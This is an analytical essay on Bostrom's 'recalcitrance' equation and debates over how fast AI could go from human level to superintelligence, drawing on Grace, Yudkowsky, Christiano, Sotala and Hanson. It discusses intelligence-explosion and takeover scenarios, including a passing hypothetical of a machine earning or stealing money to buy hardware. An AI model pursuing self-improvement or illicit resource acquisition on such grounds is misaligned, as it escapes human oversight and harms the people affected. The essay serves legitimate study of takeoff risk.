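# Does AI become easier or harder to improve near human level? Bostrom's "recalcitrance" and its critics

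## Bostrom's equation and why he expects recalcitrance to fall

Recalcitrance is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for how much effort it takes to raise a system's intelligence by a given amount. A system with high recalcitrance improves little even after a lot of work. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) introduced the term in a chapter on how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well fall around human level, so the transition would probably be quick. The economist Robin Hanson, the researcher Katja Grace and others doubted this.

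The dispute is about whether each improvement takes more effort than the last, and whether the effort that AI itself supplies grows fast enough to outpace that difficulty. These two questions are easy to confuse. Progress can speed up even when each improvement is harder than the last, as long as effort grows faster than difficulty.

### Takeoff and its three speeds

Bostrom calls the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. It begins when a machine roughly matches a representative adult who has the information sources and technical aids of a developed country in 2014. It ends at what he calls strong superintelligence, which vastly exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

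These lengths matter to him because they determine how much people could do during the takeoff. Governments could negotiate treaties and train new experts if it took decades, but if it took an afternoon they could do little beyond carrying out existing plans. How long the takeoff lasts is separate from when it begins, so someone might think human-level AI is a century away and still expect the takeoff to last a week.

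Bostrom grants that history offers no precedent for a fast or moderate takeoff. The Industrial Revolution took at least decades, and the Agricultural Revolution took centuries or millennia. He bases his case for a quicker takeoff on an analysis of what makes a system improve.

### The equation

He writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

dI/dt = O / R

The left side is the rate at which the system's intelligence, I, changes over time. O is optimization power, the effort that people or machines put into improving the system, weighted by its quality, and R is recalcitrance. Doubling O makes the system improve twice as fast, while doubling R makes it improve half as fast.

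Bostrom says the expression is "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify its terms. Grace (2014) notes in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, that it is also true by definition. Recalcitrance is effort divided by the progress it produces, so no evidence could refute the equation. The disagreement is about how O and R will change, which the equation leaves open and any forecast has to assume.

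In Bostrom's account, optimization power comes from three sources: the system itself, the project team, and whatever outside work the project can use. At the start the system contributes very little. The crossover comes when it contributes more than the other two sources combined. From then on, each gain in ability adds substantially to the effort going into the next. Bostrom does not insist that the crossover is sudden, since a system might overtake its human researchers on one development task after another.

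Most technologies are a long way from this point, as an example from Grace shows. Suppose Google makes finding things on the internet 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvements arrive about 1.0005 times as fast. A product has to do a large part of its makers' work before this feedback speeds up improvement much.

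### Why the difficulty might drop at human level

Bostrom finds that most ways of raising human intelligence get harder with time, because people tend to make the easiest improvements first. Better nutrition has already delivered its big gains in all but the poorest countries. A vast amount of work goes into making organisations more efficient, but humanity's total capacity rises by perhaps a couple of percent a year. Difficulty can also drop late in a job. In a jigsaw, the edges go together quickly, the middle is slow, and the end is easy again because few places remain.

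His clearest case of a drop at human level is whole brain emulation, which copies a particular human brain into software. The first emulation would need very advanced scanning, possibly with hundreds of machines working at industrial scale. Once it exists, programmers can improve it by changing code, for instance by adding neurons to one area of the cortex and checking whether it performs better. This is a different kind of problem from creating the first emulation, and perhaps a much easier one. Even here, Bostrom expects recalcitrance to rise again after programmers have made the obvious fixes.

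When engineers build AI from scratch, their task doesn't change so obviously at human level. For this kind of AI, Bostrom considers algorithms, content and hardware separately.

**Algorithms.** Programmers might have everything they need except one insight. When they find it, the machine could go from well below human ability to well above it without stopping in between.

Bostrom also imagines a system that contains a set of specialised problem-solvers and a general reasoner, and always uses whichever gives the better answer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the specialised part scores 50 and stays there, while the general part starts at 10 and gains 10 points a month. For four months the system still scores 50, so the work seems to achieve nothing. After that, the system gains 10 points a month. Its overall recalcitrance has fallen sharply, although work on the general part continued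 exactly as before.

His remaining point about algorithms, taken from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that people misjudge the scale of intelligence. On a scale that includes mice, chimpanzees and every other possible mind, the village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side, though people tend to picture them at opposite ends. An AI could therefore improve steadily for years while everyone still called it dumb, then cross the entire human range in a month or so. Bostrom concludes that it will "almost certainly" take longer to build a machine as smart as the village idiot than to raise that machine far above every human.

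Only the missing insight is a reason for improvement to become easier, as a commenter on Grace's summary pointed out. In the two-part system, the general reasoner improves at a steady pace, but observers don't notice. The same is true of the AI that approaches the village idiot's level. Both stories explain why a takeoff might surprise people, but not why a month of research would start to produce more improvement than before. On algorithms, Bostrom concludes only that it is hard to predict how difficult the first human-level AI will be to improve, and that it would be easy in at least some circumstances.

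A system can also become more capable by gaining content, meaning knowledge. Bostrom's example starts from TextRunner, a University of Washington project that extracted simple facts from 500 million web pages without understanding them as a person would. He imagines a distant descendant that reads at a similar speed with the comprehension of a ten-year-old. It thinks much faster than an adult and remembers more but knows far less, so it might be roughly as capable overall as a human. Within a few weeks, it reads the Library of Congress and knows more than anyone alive, without any improvement to its algorithms.

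Bostrom states that the argument holds only if the AI reaches human level without having already read this material, or without having been able to digest it.

Someone who owns intelligent software can expand its hardware by buying more computers to run more copies, or faster ones to run each copy at higher speed. In the short term, doubling the spending buys about twice as many machines. If the first human-level system ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would scale it up by a factor of thousands. Custom chips might multiply that by another ten to a hundred. Over some years, manufacturers would build new plants and chips would improve.

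Bostrom lists several obstacles here too. Demand from digital minds could bid up the price of computing. The first human-level machine might come out of a large project that already uses costly supercomputers, so its hardware could not be multiplied cheaply. He is also less sure that more computing would make minds better than that it would make them faster or more numerous. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, quotes a sharper version of this doubt from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. He suggests that AI might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which could also explain why whales and elephants, with brains bigger than ours, are not superintelligent.

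Bostrom uses the term "overhang" for a stock of unused hardware or written knowledge that a new system could exploit at once. His argument for a drop in recalcitrance relies heavily on overhangs. Grace objects that a project would probably have used these stocks on its way to human level. Overhangs also run out. Once a system has read the available written knowledge, its further progress depends on how hard it is to improve in other ways.

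### Why effort should rise as well

Bostrom says a fast takeoff could happen with constant or even moderately increasing recalcitrance if optimization power grows quickly enough. He expects optimization power to grow in two phases.

Before the crossover, the growth comes from people. A machine that reaches human level will look very promising, so its makers will hire more researchers and buy more computing power, and rivals will join in. The increase would be largest if the machine came as a surprise, because a small, obscure project could then become the focus of a worldwide research effort. After the crossover, the machine itself drives the growth. If recalcitrance stays constant at this stage, intelligence grows exponentially, and Bostrom thinks the doubling time could be seconds in some scenarios.

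For the human phase, Bostrom assumes that more money and attention bring faster progress. Grace checked this against renewable energy, where government funding in rich countries rose steeply around 1980 and then fell back. The progress curves for the technologies showed surprisingly little effect, and some were almost straight. This is a single case, and Grace says she did not look into it further, but it is a fair reason not to equate funding with optimization power.

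Grace sets out Bostrom's reasoning in ten steps and gives page numbers for those the chapter supports. One step without a page number is that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. If it did grow a lot, an easy stretch around human level would get the machine past the crossover but no further. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, but writes that "the possibility of a slow takeoff cannot be excluded."

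### A worked example

The table shows how effort and recalcitrance interact. It gives the time a system starting at I = 1 takes to reach 2, and then 4, in arbitrary units. The last two columns give the total effort each doubling uses.

| Effort supplied (O) | Recalcitrance (R) | Time, 1 to 2 | Time, 2 to 4 | Effort, 1 to 2 | Effort, 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 (constant) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
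| I | 1/I (falling) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| I | I (rising) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 6.00 |
| I² | √I (rising) | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.22 | 3.45 |

In the top three rows, the system puts all its intelligence into improving itself and nobody else helps, so O = I. With constant recalcitrance, the equation becomes dI/dt = I. This is exponential growth, with each doubling taking 0.69 units of time (the natural logarithm of 2). With R = 1/I, the equation becomes dI/dt = I². The time between two levels is then the difference between their reciprocals, which is 1 − ½ for the first doubling and ½ − ¼ for the next. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take one unit of time in total. With R = I, the system improves at a constant rate, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

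In the bottom row, recalcitrance rises and the second doubling takes almost three times as much effort as the first, yet it takes less time because the effort applied grows as the square of intelligence. That could happen if a smarter system also attracted proportionally more computers to run copies of itself. In general, if O grows as I to the power a and R as I to the power b, doublings get shorter whenever a is greater than b + 1. Whether recalcitrance rises or falls determines only the sign of b, not whether this condition holds.

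Bostrom illustrates the falling curve, R = 1/I, with numbers. He supposes that outsiders apply constant effort and that the system's ability initially doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of computing hardware and software combined. At the crossover, the system contributes as much effort as the outsiders do, so the total has doubled. Its ability then doubles again in 7.5 months. Within 17.9 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable, and at 18 months the formula gives infinite capability, though Bostrom expects physical limits to intervene before then.

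The weak point is the assumption of constant effort. In an endnote, Bostrom concedes that the semiconductor industry used more people and investment over time, so hardware alone has not improved this fast per unit of input. He thinks including software gains may make the 18-month doubling time more plausible. But if effort had to grow to sustain the doublings, recalcitrance fell more slowly than 1/I. If effort also had to double every 18 months, recalcitrance did not fall at all.

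### Benthall's case for rising recalcitrance

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) uses Bostrom's equation but assumes that recalcitrance, like optimization power, rises linearly with intelligence. The rate of improvement then approaches a constant and there is no explosion, much as in the third row of the table. Benthall expects recalcitrance to rise because a system finds the easiest improvements first and then has to search longer and longer for the rest.

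Benthall is also mistaken in writing that Bostrom does not mention the possibility of increasing recalcitrance. Bostrom raises it at the start of his discussion, in nearly the same terms, and returns to it when he argues that a fast takeoff could happen anyway. Rising recalcitrance alone also does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Benthall's result assumes that effort grows only in proportion to intelligence. If effort grows as the square of intelligence, the same linear rise in recalcitrance gives exponential growth.

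In the more original part of the paper, Benthall considers how far a machine could improve by rewriting itself. Benthall treats prediction as a necessary part of intelligence and models it with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis using data. Such a predictor can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better prior beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without data. And it can get more informative data, but this requires interacting with the outside world, and the resources needed depend on the environment. Benthall concludes that self-modification alone would not produce an intelligence explosion.

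This is a good argument against a sealed system that tries to become omniscient by thinking alone. It is much weaker against Bostrom, whose machine buys computers and reads the internet, because Benthall leaves open improvement through hardware and data. We also can't infer much about takeoff from a ceiling on accuracy or speed unless we know how far below it a human-level system would start. If the system started a million times below the ceiling, recalcitrance could stay low through a great deal of improvement.

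### What counts as a unit of intelligence

Benthall's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way and gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. Brundage, who is far more sympathetic to the book, similarly thinks that settling the dispute would take rigorous formulations of what intelligence is and how far it can be improved.

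Because intelligence has no unit, whether recalcitrance rises or falls depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. In the top row of the table, recalcitrance is constant, so going from 1 to 2 takes one unit of effort, from 2 to 4 takes two, and from 4 to 8 takes four. If we instead count intelligence in doublings, 1, 2, 4 and 8 become steps 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each step takes twice the effort of the one before, so recalcitrance now doubles at every step, even though the machine is the same and reaches each level on the same date. On this scale, Bostrom's falling curve, R = 1/I, is flat at 0.69 units of effort per step.

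Neither scale is unreasonable. Another commenter on Grace's summary asked what it would mean for one computer to be smarter than another, and whether it would be twice as smart because it computes twice as many square roots in the same time, or smarter by some fixed amount because it can predict the weather a few days further ahead.

So anyone who claims that recalcitrance gradually rises or falls has to say on what scale. But if a machine takes decades of research to reach human level and then surpasses every human after a few weeks of reading, the effort needed for each gain has dropped suddenly on any reasonable scale. Bostrom's overhangs would produce such a drop, which makes them easier to check than his 1/I curve.

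For gradual change, it is safer to compare the effort the next milestone needs with the effort available by then. If each milestone takes ten times as much work as the last but the workforce has meanwhile grown twentyfold, the milestones come faster, however we define the distance between them. Estimates of r, the return to research effort, make a similar comparison using a measurable quantity, how little computing a given AI capability needs.

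## Yudkowsky and Sotala on the gains available above human level

Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 debate with Hanson that a mind isn't very hard to improve, even without overhangs, and he developed the case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). Most of his evidence comes from human evolution.

### Cognitive reinvestment

Cognitive reinvestment means using gains in thinking ability to improve the thinker. An AI might write a better learning algorithm, adopt it, and use the extra ability to find the next improvement. Yudkowsky thinks this would be new, because farming, science and computers made further inventions easier but left the inventors' brains much the same.

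How far reinvestment gets depends on how much further improvement each improvement brings. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, in which k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling took this long only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

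Delays matter for an AI too. Building a chip factory takes years, while rewriting software might take hours, so Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to look for better code and for computers it can rent. He points out that multiplying an investment by 1.001 every hour is far better than multiplying it by 100 every year. The hourly gain compounds to a factor of more than 6,000 over a year.

In what Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because the returns to thinking are logarithmic. For example, an AI might put 1,000 units of work into improving itself and gain the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is 6.908. If it adds this gain to its original effort and tries again, the total gain rises only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, which is roughly the view Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson. If k is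 far above 1 and the delays are short, a single project's AI could race ahead of everyone else, which people in this debate call a foom.

Yudkowsky thinks a self-improving system would either stall or explode, with little in between. But the middle ground is narrow only if k stays about the same as the system improves. In Benthall's model, for instance, the system neither stalls nor explodes. Yudkowsky therefore needs evidence about how the difficulty of further improvement changes.

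### The argument from human evolution

Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts. The human brain is about four times as large, with a bigger prefrontal cortex and presumably many small changes in the wiring. Yet people have learned algebra and landed on the Moon, which no chimpanzee could do.

Yudkowsky sees no sign in the fossils that each gain in intelligence took ten times as much evolution as the one before. If it had, progress should have slowed drastically. The evolution from Australopithecus, an early ape-like relative of humans, to Homo erectus took about 3.2 million years, and the evolution from Homo erectus to modern humans took about 1.8 million. Brain size grew at a steady or slightly increasing pace, and it did not have to grow a hundredfold.

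Nobody can say whether those two periods brought equal gains in intelligence, so Yudkowsky adds indirect evidence. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that saved the energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy it used.

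Yudkowsky also takes humans' large lead in intelligence over other species as evidence that each improvement was not much harder than the last. If each step were much harder, the leading species would slow down and others would nearly catch up. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has a poison far better than the rest.

Natural selection acted on brains from outside, and Homo erectus could not redesign its own brain. In Bostrom's terms, roughly steady effort brought roughly steady gains, so recalcitrance stayed about constant. If a mind works on improving itself, its effort increases as it improves, and the same recalcitrance gives exponential growth or faster. Yudkowsky concludes that researchers who keep getting better at improving themselves "ought to go FOOM".

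None of this directly concerns minds smarter than ours. Yudkowsky answers that we know of no reason why the difficulty should rise sharply just above human level. He also thinks human brains are badly designed for science. Our neurons perform at most about a hundred steps a second, most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and we do computer science with brains that evolved largely for dealing with other people. This is good evidence that better minds are possible, but weaker evidence that they are easy to find, since a poor design can still be hard to improve.

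### How hard was evolution searching?

The evolutionary argument assumes that selection pressure for intelligence did not increase much in the later stages. If the pressure had grown a thousandfold, steady progress would mean that intelligence had become much harder to improve.

Yudkowsky accepts that the selection pressure probably grew, because competition between people depends on brains more than competition between scorpions does. But he thinks there were limits to what this could achieve. If gene B helps only animals that already have gene A, selection cannot favour B until A is common, so complicated changes have to happen in sequence. That may be why the human brain still looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain.

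He also uses a standard result from population genetics. In a population of N, a mutation that raises its carrier's fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With a 3% advantage and half a million individuals, the chance is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations. With a 0.1% advantage, the chance is 0.2% and the spread takes about 26,000 generations, or more than half a million years for humans. If the benefit of each mutation had shrunk greatly, intelligence would have almost stopped evolving.

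But this formula is about having surviving offspring, not about thinking better. If everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, a tiny mental advantage can bring many more children. Yudkowsky concedes that sexual selection could inflate the rewards like this. Rivalry for food or status could do the same, because being slightly smarter than the neighbours is enough to win. The mental gain from each mutation could then have shrunk while the reproductive reward stayed large. Yudkowsky thinks it takes a "baroque interpretation" of the record to find diminishing returns in it. The evidence makes a very steep rise in difficulty unlikely, but we have no measure of the mental gains, so it is also consistent with a moderate rise.

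A further worry is that intelligence may hardly ever evolve, and we see a success only because nobody is around to observe the failures. Yudkowsky replies that if evolution got through several very improbable steps by luck, those steps should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life on Earth, so one is unlikely to fall in the few million years since Australopithecus.

### From evolution to engineering

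AI developers don't work the way natural selection does, so what was easy for one might be hard for the other. Yudkowsky thinks engineers should generally find things easier, because they can plan ahead. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, since the half-finished versions are useless, but an engineer can imagine the finished wheel and build it.

Yudkowsky considers a world in which engineers take 80 years to build an AI as smart as Homo erectus and another 90 to match modern humans. This could happen if engineers had a huge advantage over evolution in the early stages and only a small one later. He would be astonished by this outcome, because evolution took far longer to reach Homo erectus than to get from there to us. Still, he allows that engineers might match Homo erectus on most tasks without building anything like its brain, and then find that their method doesn't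 extend to the rest of what humans do. In that case the evolutionary record would be a poor guide to how hard the later steps are.

Another possibility is that our ancestors' great leap can't be repeated. Speech and writing let people build on what others had learned, while most of what a chimpanzee learns dies with it. If this accounts for most of our advantage over chimpanzees, a better brain might not bring another leap of the same size. Yudkowsky replies that we may have only begun to benefit from sharing knowledge. AIs could copy whole skills from one to another, which people can't do. But he admits that going from no sharing to a little might matter more than going from a little to perfect sharing, and that growth records alone can't easily settle which matters more.

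*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues more firmly against the analogy. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when AI capabilities suddenly start growing much faster, as human capabilities did once culture took off. The essay attributes the human jump to causes specific to evolution. This objection is strong for systems that learn from human writing, because they start with the benefit of culture instead of having to invent it.

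Yudkowsky is much less certain about how capable a machine would have to be before self-improvement took off. Natural selection produced humans without understanding anything, so a machine might not need to match a human scientist to improve itself, but natural selection also went through perhaps 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. His median guess is a system well beyond an improved version of today's automatic code optimisers, but well short of the mathematician John von Neumann sped up and working on many problems in parallel.

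### Christiano's case for continuous progress

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered the evolutionary argument in his 2018 article "Takeoff Speeds". He and Yudkowsky debated it on 14 and 15 September 2021, in one of a series of conversations published by MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute.

Christiano considers the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff, but still a weak one. Chimpanzees are bad at science partly because evolution selected them for having offspring, not for doing science. According to a comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, accumulating knowledge brings little immediate reproductive benefit, so evolution could easily pass over a simple change that made animals better at it. AI developers want useful systems, so they would look for such a change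 early.

On this view, slightly worse systems that are almost as useful will come before an extremely capable one, and an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Christiano therefore expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He calls this a slow takeoff, but it would be far faster than today's growth, which takes more than twenty years to double the economy. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critical assessment of Christiano's reply, also describes his scenario as much faster than any mainstream view. On Bostrom's scale, the scenario would probably count as moderate.

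Yudkowsky answers that Christiano has explained why chimpanzees are useless but not why such a small genetic change made humans so capable. He argues that the change shows some small additions to a mind can improve its abilities in many fields at once, whether or not anything was selecting for them. AI developers could find such an addition just as suddenly.

Yudkowsky also denies that a small step in design must have a small effect. His example is a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out when its multiplication factor, k, is 0.999 but keeps growing when k is 1.001. A nearly critical pile existed in Chicago only about an hour before the critical one. Even if useful weaker AI systems existed for a few years, he expects that regulation and slow adoption would keep most of their effect out of the economic statistics.

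Christiano's best reply is that AI should overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do. Suppose AI makes the whole field of AI research twice as productive. The next doubling might take another six months and the one after that three. It would be strange if AI contributed almost nothing until it could double its own ability in ten seconds. Christiano makes an exception for a world in which people refuse to use AI for research and then suddenly change their minds.

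This reply is convincing as long as developers use AI in their work throughout, because AI's contribution then has time to grow. But it doesn't show that improvement gets harder near human level. Christiano mainly disputes how abruptly AI starts to supply the effort, and the ever shorter doublings he describes are themselves an accelerating takeoff. His objection also doesn't undermine the evolutionary evidence against steeply rising difficulty, since evolution produced useful minds without optimizing for them.

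Yudkowsky also doubted that there was a meaningful way to measure AI progress as a whole. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the amount of computing needed for a given task falls, which Yudkowsky thought would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel more generally criticizes the classic arguments for a discontinuity. He thinks they rely on the assumption that one system will go abruptly from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful, without enough reason to expect this rather than a gradual rise through many useful systems. He is criticizing the suddenness, so large gains above human level could still be available.

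### Sotala on the limits of prediction

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala, then at the Foundational Research Institute, asks how much more capable than humans AI could become, and how much time and what resources that would take.

He is responding to people who think extra intelligence soon stops being useful because the world is too unpredictable. Weather forecasts are less accurate further ahead because small measurement errors grow, and many kinds of prediction need exponentially more measurements to reach further into the future. On this view, a machine could be much smarter than us but hardly any better at achieving its goals.

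Like Benthall, Sotala connects intelligence with prediction. He starts from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Sotala takes this to mean learning, from as little data as possible, to predict which actions will work. AI theory has no precise account of how a system acquires this ability, so he turns to research on human experts.

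According to this research, experts have good mental representations, which they use to recognize what matters in a situation and predict what is likely to happen next. Sotala gives the example of a firefighter whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water did little, and the room was too hot and too quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed. The real fire was in a basement he didn't know about. He had sensed that something was wrong because the situation didn't match his representation of a normal kitchen fire. When experts meet something unfamiliar, they can also use mental simulation to work out how the situation might have come about and what different actions would do.

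People build these representations through practice, but only if they find out how well they did. Weather forecasters and chess masters become real experts, while stockbrokers and parole officers generally don't. Sotala explains the difference in his 2016 draft of the paper by comparing weather forecasters with intelligence analysts. Forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, while analysts face a new problem each time and may never find out.

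Sotala assumes that a superintelligence would need the same two abilities, recognising patterns and simulating what might happen. On pattern recognition, he notes that engineers used to choose which features of the data a program should use, whereas deep learning systems can discover many of these features themselves. This resembles how human experts learn which few cues matter.

For simulation, Sotala looks at a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Participants gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean missile launch, and the organisers scored them on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.5. The best participants, called superforecasters, scored 0.25 in the first year, against 0.37 for the others. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters scored 0.07. They predicted events 300 days ahead better than the others predicted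 events 100 days ahead. They also beat professional analysts who had classified information, even though the superforecasters had no special expertise in most of the subjects.

So most people are well short of the limit on questions like these, despite the noise. It is less clear how far superforecasters are from it, and so how much a superhuman AI could improve on them. On some questions there may be hardly any room for improvement. In an earlier study, Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasting was impossible.

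Sotala concludes that the limits to prediction are real but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. In his view, humans may be far from those limits, and AI may not take long to surpass us. He says only that AI gaining significant real-world capabilities in a relatively brief time "cannot be ruled out". In the abstract of the 2016 draft, he went further and called it plausible that AI systems could become major or even dominant actors within days or weeks. The abstract of the later version omits this claim.

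The draft also states that we have no meaningful minimum for how long it would take to reach superhuman ability. But not knowing a minimum is no evidence that the time is short. Sotala's account of expertise suggests that the time would depend partly on how quickly a system can find out whether its ideas work. An AI improving a short program can test thousands of versions in a day. To find out whether a new way of training large models is better, it may have to train a large model, which can take weeks or months however clever the AI is.

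## Hanson, Grace and others who expect no fall at human level

Robin Hanson agrees that machines will keep getting better at mental work and will eventually do almost all of it better than people. He disputes that a single project could get there far ahead of everyone else. In the scenario he rejects, a machine built with a tiny share of the world's resources at first usually loses to one person with ordinary tools, but within weeks it can take over the world. He has argued against this since 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated it on the blog they then shared.

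### Hanson's many small tools

Hanson thinks "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks. The brain does these tasks by combining many specialised parts refined by evolution, and software does them by combining modules written by programmers. A machine that is better at nearly everything would need better versions of thousands of modules, so there is no single place to improve it. Hanson compares this to industry, which took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. He imagines that someone in the year 1000 who heard that industry was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the city square.

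If Hanson is right, there is probably no single missing insight of the kind Bostrom describes. Researchers would reach human level through many small improvements and would need many more to get beyond it. Hanson worked in AI for nine years and says he never saw a choice of architecture (a system's overall design) make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

In 2008 Hanson thought AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat drew the same lesson from Eurisko, a program that could rewrite its own rules of thumb. Eurisko won a national tournament of a space-battle game in 1981, but its self-improvement petered out. Lenat then started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, which Hanson admired.

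Another of Hanson's examples is Douglas Engelbart, whose team in California developed the mouse and an early system of linked documents in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted the team to use its tools to build better tools, and so on. The tools were years ahead of their time, but the team never pulled away from the rest of the computer industry. So a feedback loop alone is not enough to give a team a runaway lead. The example is weaker evidence about an AI that does the research itself, because Engelbart's tools helped people write down and share ideas, but people still had to come up with them.

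Hanson mainly asks Bostrom how one project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Better software makes it easier to write software, but for other companies too. A project could keep its advances secret, but then it couldn't sell them and would have less money to grow. Hanson thinks a sudden gain is more plausible in brain emulation, since an emulation that almost works isn't very useful.

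Most of this is about how far one project could get ahead, not how hard AI is to improve. The whole industry could still speed up together, and Hanson expects something like that. In a later summary of his position, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he writes that the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade, sometime in the next few centuries. After that it may double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now.

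### How lumpy is innovation?

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson argues that most innovation isn't "lumpy", his term for progress that comes in a few large steps. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 onwards, and in every academic field, the most cited papers get only a small share of all citations. Big ideas usually need many smaller ones before they work, which evens out the overall pace. The locomotive example is more relevant than the citation figures, which are weak evidence because they measure how much attention an idea gets, not how much it improves a machine.

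Lumpiness also affects how much warning people would get. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, it has about a 0.5% chance of arriving next year. If it depends on thousands of small discoveries and researchers have made only half of them, it almost certainly won't arrive next year.

In 2019 Hanson thought AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a large jump in progress, but no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. His timeline now looks far too long. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that by late 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one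 of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours.

Language models are also evidence against Hanson's picture of the mind. He was right that a capable system needs an enormous amount of content, but a general learning method extracted that content from text, so nobody had to enter it by hand. The resulting models can translate, program and do mathematics, which makes them look more like one broadly useful tool than hundreds of specific ones.

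Hanson's doubts about a local explosion have held up better. Several companies have built models of similar ability, each through a long series of releases. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* notes that few people still think an overnight foom is plausible, because experiments and training take time.

### Grace on the overhangs

Hanson doubts that one project could outpace the rest of the world. Grace examines Bostrom's reasons for expecting recalcitrance to fall and finds the case for a faster takeoff weak.

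She objects to the content overhang because a weaker machine would have gained from reading long before any machine could understand the Library of Congress as well as Bostrom imagines. Its makers would therefore already have given it most of the internet. The same applies to hardware. If more computers make a system better and are cheap to buy, a project would already be using a lot of them.

A defender of Bostrom could reply that the ability to use these resources might itself arrive suddenly. Perhaps a system slightly below human level can't understand a book at all, so the library is useless to it until it has the right algorithm. This is possible, but we would need a reason to expect comprehension to arrive in one step, and the existence of unread books doesn't provide one. A defender could also reply that a human-level machine could earn or steal money and buy more hardware. That would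 matter a lot to nine people in a basement, but much less to a project that a government or a large company already funds.

The history of language models mostly supports Grace. Models learn to read by training on text, so developers trained them on much of the public internet while they were still bad at simple arithmetic. No machine reached human-level comprehension before it had access to a large body of text. Still, a model may not learn everything useful from a text the first time, and a better learning method might get more from the same text, so some of the content overhang could remain.

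Developers have also not left large amounts of cheap hardware unused, since they train their models on enormous clusters. But once a cluster has finished training a model, it can run many copies of it. In an example from 80,000 Hours, 10 million digital workers fit three years of progress into one, and about 270 million could be running a year later, a tripling for each ordinary year of progress. This would greatly increase optimization power without making the next improvement easier to find, so it supports Bostrom on effort but not on recalcitrance.

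Bostrom's arguments about algorithms don't persuade Grace either. Only the missing insight would cause a real drop in recalcitrance, and she thinks such insights rarely matter on a large scale. The argument also isn't specific to intelligence, since someone could say the same about any unfinished project.

The remaining argument is that effort would grow. Grace accepts that a promising machine would attract more money and researchers, but so do many projects that never contribute nearly as much to their own progress as the rest of the world does. Bostrom doesn't estimate how much effort would grow, or how much a system would need to reach the crossover. Without those numbers, she sees nothing in the argument that distinguishes AI from other technologies.

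### How often technologies jump

Grace helped found AI Impacts, a research group that looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. Its researchers examined nearly forty trends, such as the height of the tallest structure, the span of the longest bridge and the time it took to send a message across the Atlantic. They chose many of the trends because someone had suggested there was a jump in them.

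AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a speed record has been rising by 1 km/h a year and then rises by 101 km/h in one year, it has reached the new speed 100 years early. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years as discontinuities and those of more than a hundred as large.

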